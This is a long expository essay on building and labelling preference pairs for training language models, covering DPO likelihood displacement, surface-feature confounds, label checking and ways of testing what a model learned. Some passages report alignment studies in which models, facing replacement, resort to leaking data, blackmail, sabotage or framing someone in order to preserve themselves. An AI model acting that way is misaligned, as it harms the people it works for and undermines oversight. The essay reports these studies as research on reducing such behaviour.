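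Other results are mixed too. *Learning from direct instruction* (Glogger-Frey, Gaus and Renkl, 2017) describes the evidence on inventing as contradictory and suggests that students may need practice at inventing. In *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning* (Roelle and Berthold, 2016), some learners had to invent something after comparing the cases. This helped those who had found only one similarity or difference, but slightly hindered those who had found all the relevant features.

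Contrasting cases do not always produce distant transfer either. Chase, Malkiewich and Kumar (2018), in *Contrasting Cases Enhance Transfer of Physics Knowledge from an Engineering Design Task*, asked 63 graduate students to build a freestanding Lego structure that could extend 10.5 inches over the edge of a table. During the task, some analysed contrasting structures, some analysed single structures, and some just kept building. All then read an explanation of centre of mass. Contrasting cases improved scores on problems close to the lesson but not on more distant ones. They also did not make people more likely to notice the underlying principle. In every group, people who noticed it did better on the distant problems.

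The students' goal may also matter. *Learning and Transfer from an Engineering Design Task* (Malkiewich, 2018) reports two experiments with a similar building task, in which students whose goal was to learn transferred more than students whose goal was to build a good structure.

The Freiburg result makes it doubtful that students have to invent the rule themselves. Giving students a finished solution is also a form of telling, so telling first isn't always harmful. It may be harmful mainly when it lets students get every answer without comparing the cases.

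### Giving a model the reasons before the examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026) tested a way to explain training examples to a model before it sees them. Many developers write a specification, a document that describes how their model should behave. Li and colleagues generated varied texts discussing such a specification and trained a model on them after its general training on text. They then trained it to imitate examples of the desired behaviour.

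The first experiment used toy conversations about cheese. They expressed preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie, that could reflect a taste for affordable things or for American things. One copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model first trained on texts that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on texts that explained them by attachment to America. Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The texts had less effect on models that never saw the cheese conversations.

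This resembles the problem of confounded preference pairs, where "prefer the accurate reply" and "prefer the longer reply" both fit every example. The explanation settled which value to learn, which the cheese examples had left open.

A second experiment tested more serious behaviour. In the test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The examples were simple conversations, quite unlike the test.

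Explanatory texts followed by examples reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Examples with written reasoning but no explanatory texts reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. The texts alone and the examples alone were both much less effective than the combination. The combination's advantage shrank with more data, and on Qwen3-32B a large enough set of examples with reasoning worked about as well.

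Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. Starting from five rules, they wrote one specification that explained the purpose of each rule and another, equally long, that divided each into many narrower rules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with narrower rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to zero with explanations and to 2% with narrower rules.

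Explaining the distinction before the examples helped the models, but Li and colleagues did not train any model on the explanation after the examples. Their experiments therefore don't show which order is better, and they don't conflict with the results from students. They resemble Schwartz and Bransford's third study, in which examples and explanation together also did far better than either alone.

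Telling the students the formula first hurt them because they no longer needed to compare the companies. This may not apply to DPO. A model that has trained on an explanation may already prefer the candid reply, but DPO measures change from a frozen copy of the model. If the developer makes that copy after the explanatory stage, the margin on every pair still starts at zero, and each pair pushes the model with its full initial strength. Imitation is different because the push towards a demonstrated word weakens as that word becomes more probable. Li and colleagues used imitation, and their examples still added a great deal.

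The texts may also have worked in some way other than explaining the examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the hypothesis that models trained on stories of misbehaving AI come to behave like the AI in those stories. Texts about a well-behaved AI could have the opposite effect even if they explained nothing, which might account for some of the fall in harmful behaviour. This explains the cheese result less well, because there the texts had their full effect only in combination with the examples.

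### Putting the reasons in the replies

A developer can also include reasons in the examples themselves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested the model on scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of trials.

They first trained the model to imitate about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Although the transcripts closely resembled the test, the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to consider ethical questions carefully, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again resisted every temptation, but it more often discussed its values and why it was declining. Training on the best of these sets lowered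 the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when the sets contained equal numbers of transcripts.

A very different set of examples worked just as well with much less text. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, which a model had rewritten in a final revision to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The rate of harmful behaviour was about 1% with that revision and 19% without it.

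Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an example matter more than the action. Their results fit this, but the instructions and the revision may have improved the replies in other ways, such as by making them more careful or more deferential. A cleaner test would take one set of replies and replace only the sentences that give reasons with unrelated text of the same length. The study also shares several researchers and a type of test with the work on explanatory texts, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

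Both studies used imitation, where every reply is a good one. In a preference pair, adding a reason only to the winner creates a new surface feature, since the winner is then longer and contains words such as "because". A developer can avoid this by giving both replies a reason:

| Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|
| "The total is wrong because the formula leaves out the last invoice." | "The total is right because the formula takes in the last invoice." |

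Both replies have 12 words and the same form, but only one gives a true reason. The set would still need matching pairs in which the formula does include the last invoice and the second reply is the better one.

### Attaching a reason to the label

People who label pairs often know why they chose a reply, but an ordinary label doesn't record the reason. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use these reasons to train reward models for robots. Suppose a person always prefers a robot arm to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The reward model can't learn from these choices whether size or colour matters, unless the person adds a reason such as "because it picks up the large box".

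Their method turns both the robot's movements and the reason into lists of numbers. Call the first list $\phi$ and the second $\psi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi = \phi_\parallel + \phi_\perp, \qquad \phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi$$

Both $\phi_\parallel$ and $\phi_\perp$ contribute to the score. One term in the loss requires $\phi_\parallel$'s contribution to account for the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, another term penalises any difference in $\phi_\perp$'s contribution between the two options. In effect, the method treats each labelled pair as a preference on the stated reason and a tie on everything else.

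We can calculate the benefit for a linear scorer. In the earlier example, half of the confounded pairs had a difference of (1, 1) in candour and length and half had (0.5, 1), and training on them gave weights of (0, 1). If every label comes with the reason "because it is more candid", the choices have to be fitted using the candour weight alone, so $0.625\,w_c = 0.75$ and $w_c = 1.2$. The penalty reduces the length weight to zero. This gives the same weights, (1.2, 0), as adding an equal number of opposed pairs, without the developer having to write them.

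That calculation assumes the scorer already has a separate feature for candour and that the reason refers to it. A network that is still learning to describe what it sees could connect the phrase "large box" with redness, because the two occur together in every pair. A reason therefore narrows the choice of rule only if the model already links the words to the right feature or can learn the link from other examples. Large language models probably have such links for "candid" or "wrong total", but are less likely to have them for vaguer reasons such as "more helpful".

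In tests where the correlation between colour and size changed, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. Robots trained with its scores also did up to twice as well on new tasks. The experiments used simulated robots, so they are only indirect evidence for the idea in text.

Some evidence comes from reward models for text. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes turning the reasons people gave for their choices in HelpSteer3 into checklists of separate points. Its reward models write out a justification before they choose a reply. Training them on the checklists, rather than only on which reply people preferred, raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for one with 30 billion. Human reasons evidently contain useful information that the preference labels lack, though we can't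 tell from average scores whether the models rely less on surface features.

A learner can also make the correct choice for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) calls this "spurious correctness" and gives the example of a reward model that picks the better reply but credits the reply's bullet points, when what made it better was its empathy. The students who solved density problems without noticing the ratio had similarly missed what mattered. A model's written justification also may not be what determined its choice.

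### Separating the order from the explanation

Reasons seem to help both people and models, but the evidence about timing comes only from people. A student who has the formula can decide to stop looking for a pattern, whereas a model makes no such decision in training, which moves its parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. Still, the cheese experiment is good evidence that an explanation can make one rule easier for a model to learn than another that fits the examples equally well.

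The invoice example could extend that experiment to preference pairs. Several copies of a model would train with DPO on the same confounded pairs, in which the candid reply is always longer, and each would also train on one of these sets of documents, all of equal length:

| Documents | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Good replies correct errors because people act on the figures | Tests whether reasons favour candour |
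| Good replies are thorough because people want detail | Tests whether reasons can favour length instead |
| Good replies correct errors, with examples of the rule but no reasons | Separates the reason from the rule |
| Unrelated subjects | Controls for the extra training |

If explanations narrow down which rule a model learns, the first two copies will choose differently on opposed pairs about unfamiliar mistakes, even though they trained on the same preferences. Training other copies on the documents but not the pairs would measure the effect of the documents alone.

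To test timing, three copies of the model would train on each set of documents, one before the pairs, one among them and one after them. The frozen copy for DPO should be saved at the same point relative to the pairs each time. The last material a model trains on may influence it more because nothing has overwritten it, so every copy should finish with the same neutral conversations. Each condition would also need several runs with different random seeds, which Li and colleagues also used.

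Based on the classroom results, explaining the distinction after the pairs should work best. If only the content of the explanation matters to a model, all three orders should work equally well. Detecting a difference between the orders requires unfamiliar test pairs, because the students who learned the formula first did just as well on routine problems.

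## Labelling and training on pairs that are hard to tell apart

Even when a distinction is well explained, a pair teaches it badly if the labeller marks the wrong reply, or if training on the pair makes good replies less likely. Researchers often blame both problems on pairs that are hard to tell apart. This description covers two different properties, which are similarity in wording and structure, and a small quality margin, meaning that one reply is only slightly better than the other.

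### Similar replies and small quality margins

The table shows four replies to the user who claims the invoices total 445. Each is paired with the same better reply, "The total is wrong. The four invoices come to 505."

| | Large quality margin | Small quality margin |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the better reply | "The total is right. The four invoices come to 445." | "The total is wrong. The four invoices come to about 505." |
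| Dissimilar | "Great work! Your spreadsheet is neatly laid out, and I can't see any problems with it." | "Adding up column B by hand gives me 505 rather than 445, so the formula may need checking." |

The reply at the top left completes the near-miss pair. The reply at the bottom right is nearly as good as the better reply but differs from it in length, tone and structure.

In real data, too, the two properties don't always occur together. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the ratings that language models had given to paired replies in UltraFeedback with the distance between the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Pairs with a larger gap in ratings tended to have closer embeddings. Pang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect that the embedding model is responsible,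 but the result doesn't support the idea that a small margin means similar replies.

Two of the pairs with the smallest gap show how much such pairs can vary. In one, the replies differ only in whether people infuse ideas "into" or "to" a brainstorming session. In the other, a user asks "How have you been?", and one reply explains that an AI has no feelings while the other is a cheerful "I'm doing well". In each pair, both replies had the same rating, but the dataset marks one as preferred.

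### Which differences labellers weigh most

When people choose between two options, they tend to give alignable differences more weight than nonalignable ones. *Structure mapping in analogy and similarity* (Gentner and Markman, 1997) describes a 1995 experiment by Markman and Medin in which people chose between video games and were more likely to mention alignable differences when justifying their choices. It also cites a 1996 study by Lindemann and Markman in support.

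People's justifications may not reveal what decided their choices, but an older experiment by Kahneman and Tversky measured willingness to act. People imagined buying a $125 jacket and a $15 calculator, and could save $5 by going to another shop. They were more willing to go if the $5 came off the calculator than if it came off the jacket, although the total saving was the same. They seem to have compared the two shops' prices item by item.

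If labellers do the same with replies, they will give too little weight to anything that only one reply contains. Suppose one reply explains that the formula stops a row early, and the other leaves this out but has a politer opening. The openings are easy to compare because they fill the same role, but the explanation has no counterpart in the other reply.

Suppose the explanation makes the first reply better by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale and its blunt opening makes it worse by 0.6. The first reply is then better by 0.4, so an unbiased judge would choose it about 60% of the time. A judge who gives the explanation half its proper weight would see a difference of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and choose the first reply about 48% of the time. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the wrong label more certain.

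These numbers are invented, and the experiments concerned products and prices, so nobody knows how large the effect is for replies. An easy precaution is to have labellers answer the same questions about each reply before they choose, such as "Does it give the right total?" and "Does it say what went wrong?" The missing explanation then appears as a "no" next to a "yes", which is an alignable difference.

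Near-miss pairs largely avoid this problem because the difference that decides the winner is itself alignable.

### Labels when quality is nearly equal

The next table shows how the effect of a judge's bias depends on the quality margin, assuming that the worse reply is longer and that a biased judge adds half a point for length.

| Quality margin | Unbiased judge picks the better reply | Biased judge picks the better reply |
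|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% |

The same bias reverses the usual choice in the first row and makes little difference in the last. A bias of this size is plausible for an automated judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a 60.1% preference for padded responses, which corresponds to about 0.4 points if the padding left quality unchanged. Small margins are also common, with ratings differing by less than 1.5 points in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs.

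Many developers use language models to label or check pairs, so it matters whether the models notice bad labels. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, with one sentence supposed to be acceptable and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. In 19 pairs, no more than half chose the intended sentence. For example, they split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from".

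Three language models chose between the sentences in each pair. They agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Agreement is a poor measure of a checker when most labels are right, because approving all 348 labels without reading them would be correct for about 95% of them.

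When the models instead rated each sentence separately, they caught 38% to 52% of the bad labels but also rejected many good pairs. The wrongly rejected pairs tended to be harder. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on pairs in English and Quebec French whose labels people supported. These smaller models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that the main filter had rejected than on those it had accepted. In a repeat in Dutch, the gap was 13.4 points.

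The detection rates are rough because the English set has only 19 bad labels. The planned comparison with a panel of three people was inconclusive. The result about difficult pairs is much better supported. If it also holds for preference pairs, a developer who lets a language model delete doubtful near-misses will lose many of the pairs that are most useful for training. A developer can test a label checker by swapping the labels on 50 pairs known to be correct and counting how many swaps it catches.

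### Why the preferred reply can become less likely

Even with correct labels, DPO can make the preferred reply less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities. Suppose both replies start with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the preferred reply to −12 and the rejected one to −16. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, even though the model is now about seven times less likely to give the preferred reply.

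Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good replies, but that probability can also go to replies with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

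A simple example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its internal state by a stored vector for that word. Suppose each vector is a single number, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1 − (−2) = +1, the same direction as "Yes".

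| Shift in the model's state | "Yes" | "No" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| 1 | 46% | 53% | 1% |
| 2 | 86% | 13% | 0.1% |

"No" gains on "Never" throughout, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. (This example keeps the stored vectors fixed, while the full theory also lets them change during training.) On the same scale, a pair that prefers "wrong" to "right" should be safer, because the two words are at opposite ends and training pushes towards "wrong". However, a real model may store them close together because they occur in similar sentences.

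### What kind of similarity matters?

Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the model's internal states, called the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal states as it processes the preferred reply, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected reply. The score was tested by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores in a set, the further the probability of the preferred replies fell, except in the sets with the lowest scores, where it rose.

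In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the number of edits separating the two texts in a pair did not predict displacement. Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024 that pairs differing by only a few edits caused it. So replies that look alike to a reader do not necessarily cause displacement.

The CHES score can also depend on response length, which is a surface feature. If every internal state were the same unit vector, the score for a winner of $n_w$ words and a loser of $n_l$ words would be $n_w(n_l - n_w)$. In the invoice example, the near-miss pair would score 0, the opposed pair 200 and the confounded pair −600. Removing high-scoring pairs would therefore remove opposed pairs first and keep the confounded ones. Razin and colleagues noticed the link with length and used an adjusted score for filtering.

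Later work has not settled how much similarity matters. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives conditions under which the winner's probability falls when the replies are similar, and *GAW-PO* (2026) calls this a particular risk when only a few tokens differ. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the studies that attributed the fall to similar pairs measured similarity in different ways.

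*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that displacement can also occur because pairs with related content interfere with one another. One training step on one pair raised the winner's probability as intended, but interference appeared when the model trained on many related pairs. The "No" and "Never" experiment shows that displacement can occur without such interference, at least over more than one step.

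### When both replies are refusals

Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, but displacement made them refuse much less often. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and a refusal always ranked above a reply that complied. For more than 70% of prompts, both replies were refusals, so a reward model picked the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

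Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and made refusals more common. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful reply tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two harmful replies. The pairs of two refusals were both similar in meaning and close in quality, so this experiment can't show which property caused the drop.

Choosing the winner at random between two refusals gave similar results. Equal-value pairs also get random labels, so using them with DPO may carry the same risk. Including each pair in both orders should reduce this risk, because the two updates cancel as long as the replies' scores are equal. A reward model doesn't have this problem, since it only scores replies and doesn't assign them probabilities.

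### A test with near-identical outputs

The closest test of near-miss pairs uses a task in which a model reads a text and fills in a structured record. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) first trained six models to imitate correct records. They then paired correct records, marked as preferred, with copies that had one plausible error, such as a label the model often confused with the right one. Other copies had a missing or extra entry.

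The table shows how three training methods changed the models' scores for labelling clinical messages, compared with imitation alone. The scores are out of 100 and reflect both how many of the model's labels were correct and how many of the correct labels it found. DPOP, Pal and colleagues' remedy for displacement, adds a penalty when the winner's probability falls below its starting value. TAB-PO instead adds supervised training on each token of the winner that the model gives a probability below 87%.

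| Model | DPO | DPOP | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.10 | −3.62 | +5.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.32 | −0.23 | +5.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.70 | −1.55 | +4.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.25 | +0.33 | +3.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.37 | +3.42 | +6.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.29 | −0.06 | +1.28 |

Ordinary DPO made four of the six models worse, even though every pair had a clear right answer. DPOP helped only slightly. Fodeh and colleagues' explanation is that training can make the winner as a whole more likely relative to the loser while making some of the winner's tokens less likely. In the invoice pair, training might make "wrong" more likely and "505" less likely, as long as the probabilities of "right" and "445" fall further. The model would then point out the error more often but give the correct total less often.

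*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) supports this explanation, since it traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. *TD-DPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to sycophancy in conversations about autism therapy. It builds pairs that differ in a few key tokens and weights those tokens differently from the shared ones.

Another approach is to replace the DPO loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that a replacement must meet to limit displacement, and one loss that meets this condition reduced displacement.

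Fodeh and colleagues did not compare near-miss pairs with looser ones, so the TAB-PO results don't show that near-misses are worse. Some of TAB-PO's gain may come from more supervised training. Still, anyone using DPO on near-misses has good reason to protect the tokens that carry the right answer.

### Should developers remove difficult pairs?

Some researchers recommend removing pairs that are difficult for a model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by splitting a dataset in half, training a model on each half with DPO and recording its loss on the other half. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. On UltraFeedback, including the harder half of the pairs lowered the win rate of four models by 9.4% overall.

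Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from leaving out the hard ones. Larger models could use more of the data. The best share to train on was 64% for a model with three billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity.

They also tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, by reversing the labels of the hardest 40%. This did not help. But if about half of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would introduce as many errors as it corrected, so the test can't rule out widespread mislabelling.

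Filtering by loss has the same weakness as filtering by unadjusted CHES scores. If length usually goes with the better reply, a model trained on half the data will have a high loss on opposed pairs, where the shorter reply is better, and the filter will remove the pairs that could correct the model's bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, though they did not check whether removing these pairs was the reason.

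Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give the opposite advice. They use a separate model that has already had preference training to score both responses, and keep the pairs where the winner's implicit score minus the loser's is lowest. Training on the 10% of pairs chosen this way did better than training on the full set in more than two-thirds of cases. They argue that DPO updates the model more strongly when the gap is small. But the pairs that the separate model gets wrong come first in their ranking, and these could be useful opposed pairs or labelling mistakes.

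The two studies measured difficulty with different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they show that difficulty alone is a poor reason to keep or remove a pair. A developer who filters pairs should compare the share of opposed pairs before and after filtering, and read a sample of the removed pairs.

### Training on hard pairs by imitation

In a third approach, MixDPO, Pang and colleagues sort pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest and use DPO on most of them. On the last 7,387 pairs, where the ratings differ by less than half a point, they train the model to imitate the preferred reply and leave out the rejected one. Imitation directly raises the probability of the preferred reply, so it avoids displacement on those pairs.

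On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4%, and that of Mistral-7B from 5.1% to 7.7%. But on Arena-Hard, another set of prompts, Llama's win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The results also depended heavily on the cut-off. When Pang and colleagues used imitation for all pairs with a rating gap below 1.5, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

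Neither MixDPO nor the filtering experiments tested near-miss pairs specifically. A near-miss pair about the invoices would probably have a large rating gap, so MixDPO would treat it as easy and use DPO. Gao and colleagues' method would classify the same pair as easy for a model that can add up the invoices and hard for one that can't. Both groups also used ordinary collections of pairs, in which similarity, subject and label quality varied together.

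### Easy-to-hard training and progressive alignment

Sorting pairs from easy to hard resembles progressive alignment, an effect found in children. In 1996, Laura Kotovsky and Dedre Gentner studied four-year-olds who had to match pictures by a shared pattern. The children could match a small-large-small row of shapes to another row that varied in size, but had trouble matching it to a light-dark-light row. They did better on the harder matches if they practised the easier ones first. Comparing similar cases seems to have helped them notice a pattern they could then recognise in less similar ones.

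"Easy" means something different in each case, which weakens the resemblance. The children's easy comparisons were between very similar examples of the same pattern. In Pang and colleagues' easy pairs, one reply was much better than the other, regardless of how similar the two were. Under DPO, the similarity that helped the children might cause displacement.

The evidence on whether order matters for models is also mixed. Pang and colleagues got better results from sorted pairs than from shuffled ones, while Gao and colleagues saw little difference after removing the hard pairs.

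An experiment closer to the children's task would keep the quality margin large throughout. One copy of a model would train on near-miss pairs about invoices, then on looser pairs about invoices, then on pairs about contracts and dates. Another copy would train on the same pairs in random order. If the first copy became more candid than the second about new kinds of mistakes, that would be evidence of something like progressive alignment.

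### Comparing training methods under misleading cues

If DPO has trouble with similar replies, a developer might prefer a different method. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training on correct answers, DPO, and KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. They trained Llama models of three sizes on data with a misleading cue in either 10% or 90% of examples. In one task, the cue was an irrelevant date that appeared only in correct answers.

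No method was best overall. Supervised training gave accuracies of about 40% to 48% on most questions about a document, compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO, but DPO and KTO did better on school mathematics. All three did poorly on most instruction-following tasks. Increasing the share of misleading examples from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but sometimes it made little difference or raised it.

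This comparison doesn't isolate reliance on the cue, since a method can score higher because it teaches the task better. It also doesn't vary how similar the replies are. The results suggest that replacing DPO with imitation won't reliably prevent a model from learning a surface feature. Imitation also has a drawback, because a model trained only on "The four invoices come to 505" never learns that 445 was the mistake to avoid.

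### Choices for each combination

The evidence supports treating the four combinations of similarity and quality margin differently.

| Kind of pair | Labelling | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Similar, large margin | One careful judge is usually enough, with a script to check any figures | Use a reward model, or DPO with extra supervised training on the tokens that carry the right answer |
| Similar, small margin | Allow "equal" as an answer | Leave the pair out of DPO, or imitate the better reply |
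| Dissimilar, large margin | Ask for the reason as well as the choice | Use DPO or a reward model, and balance surface features across the set |
| Dissimilar, small margin | Use a checklist and several judges, and allow "equal" | Train a reward model on the pair as a tie if the replies match on every intended feature; otherwise imitate the better reply or leave the pair out |

For the near-miss pair about the invoices, the extra supervised training would cover "wrong" and "505". The pair that differs only in "about" is hardly worth labelling. The pair with the hand-added column could be a useful tie, but only if the developer considers both replies equally candid.

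Whichever pairs developers use for DPO, they should track the average log-probability of the preferred replies during training. If it falls, reading some of the model's new replies will show whether they are still good, since the average doesn't measure their quality.

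## Testing whether the intended distinction was learned

Developers usually check a trained model by measuring its accuracy on pairs held out from training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training pairs, but not which rule it learned. If the candid reply is longer in 90% of the training pairs, it will be longer in about 90% of the held-out pairs, and a model that uses only length will do well on both. The hotel model described earlier passed this kind of test despite relying on irrelevant details.

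Teachers face the same problem. In the 2011 classroom experiment, students who learned the density formula first did as well on word problems as those who invented an index, but they did much worse when a new topic called for a ratio.

Psychologists use the term "near transfer" for applying what was learned to problems much like those studied, which in the invoice example would be other spreadsheets with other totals. Far transfer is applying it to problems that look different but depend on the same principle, such as a misread contract. John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that both measures miss something, because people who can't yet solve a new problem may still be better prepared to learn how. To measure this preparation for future learning, researchers give people new material to study and compare how much they learn from it. A developer could do the same with two copies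 of a model, one trained on the invoices and one not, by briefly training both on the same 50 pairs about contracts and comparing how much each improves.

### Can surface features alone predict the labels?

The easiest test to run comes before training. A script counts surface features such as length, bold text and headings, and a simple classifier predicts the winner of each pair from those counts alone. The classifier can combine several weak cues, while the cue-accuracy formula given earlier covers only one at a time.

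In the formatting test described earlier, Curci and colleagues left out length and put all responses to the same prompt in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not benefit from having already seen a test prompt. For one pair of authors, the classifier separated winners from losers perfectly.

A high score may be justified if the prompt asked for a particular format. Curci and colleagues argue that both responses should then have that format, so it couldn't predict the winner. But the losing response may have lost because it ignored the format, so someone should read a sample of the pairs to check. The classifier should also be run on each subject separately, because opposite patterns in mathematics and coding can cancel out when the subjects are combined. A low score rules out a problem only with the features on the list, and others could still predict the winner.

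### Removing and reversing the cue

After training the model, a developer can compare its accuracy on pairs where the cue favours the better reply, pairs where it favours neither, and pairs where it favours the worse one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for length and formatting.

In most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so differences between authors can't reveal which one is correct. GPT-4o then rewrote each response in three versions, one short, one detailed in plain text and one detailed with formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. In the Easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

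The first three rows below are from 2024. The last two are from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*.

| Reward model (accuracy, %) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
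| Gemma-2-9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average but opposite biases. BTRM is 56 points more accurate when style favours the correct response, while SOLAR is 12 points less accurate. SOLAR's high Hard score therefore comes partly from a preference for plain answers. A developer judging a model needs both the Normal score and the gap between the Easy and Hard scores.

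Wang and colleagues cut this gap from 45 points to 17 without collecting new data. They estimated how increasing each training pair's weight would change the reward model's loss on the three parts of RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs to favour Hard at the expense of Easy and retrained the model. The average barely changed, so the smaller gap would not have been visible from the average alone.

As a side effect, the reweighting made the model worse at preferring the helpful answer when a harmless question sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to training pairs in which a long answer is preferred to a short refusal. They also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so it was no longer an independent test. A developer who uses reversed-cue pairs to repair a training set likewise needs new ones for the final test.

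### Changing only a surface feature

Accuracy changes only when the model switches its choice, so it can miss a weaker reliance on a cue. A more sensitive test changes one surface feature of a reply and measures how far the score moves. Moya and colleagues summarise this over $N$ held-out equal-value pairs as

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2$$

where $m_n$ is the difference between the two scores in pair $n$. Squaring stops opposite shifts from cancelling but hides their direction, so the plain average is worth reporting too, always subtracting in the same order (padded minus concise, for example). A confident model also has larger score differences everywhere. The shift is therefore easier to interpret next to the one that comes from changing the intended feature.

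In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to an older benchmark, RewardBench, including adding typos, paraphrasing the text and surrounding it with quotation marks. They also noticed that in RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct response always had its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The benchmark had the same flaw as a confounded training set, so high scores on it had concealed the models' reliance on format.

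### The same value in unfamiliar situations

Testing far transfer takes the most work, because someone has to write and check new situations. For candour, these might include a wrong date in an email, a misread clause in a contract, and cases where the user is right. The better reply should be the shorter one in half of the pairs. Otherwise, a model that favours longer replies could pass this test too.

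A model may also fail because it misunderstands the contract. To rule this out, a developer can first ask it what the clause means, without mentioning the user's reading, and include only the cases where it answers correctly. The test should also have the model write its own replies, since a model that ranks two replies correctly may not write the better one.

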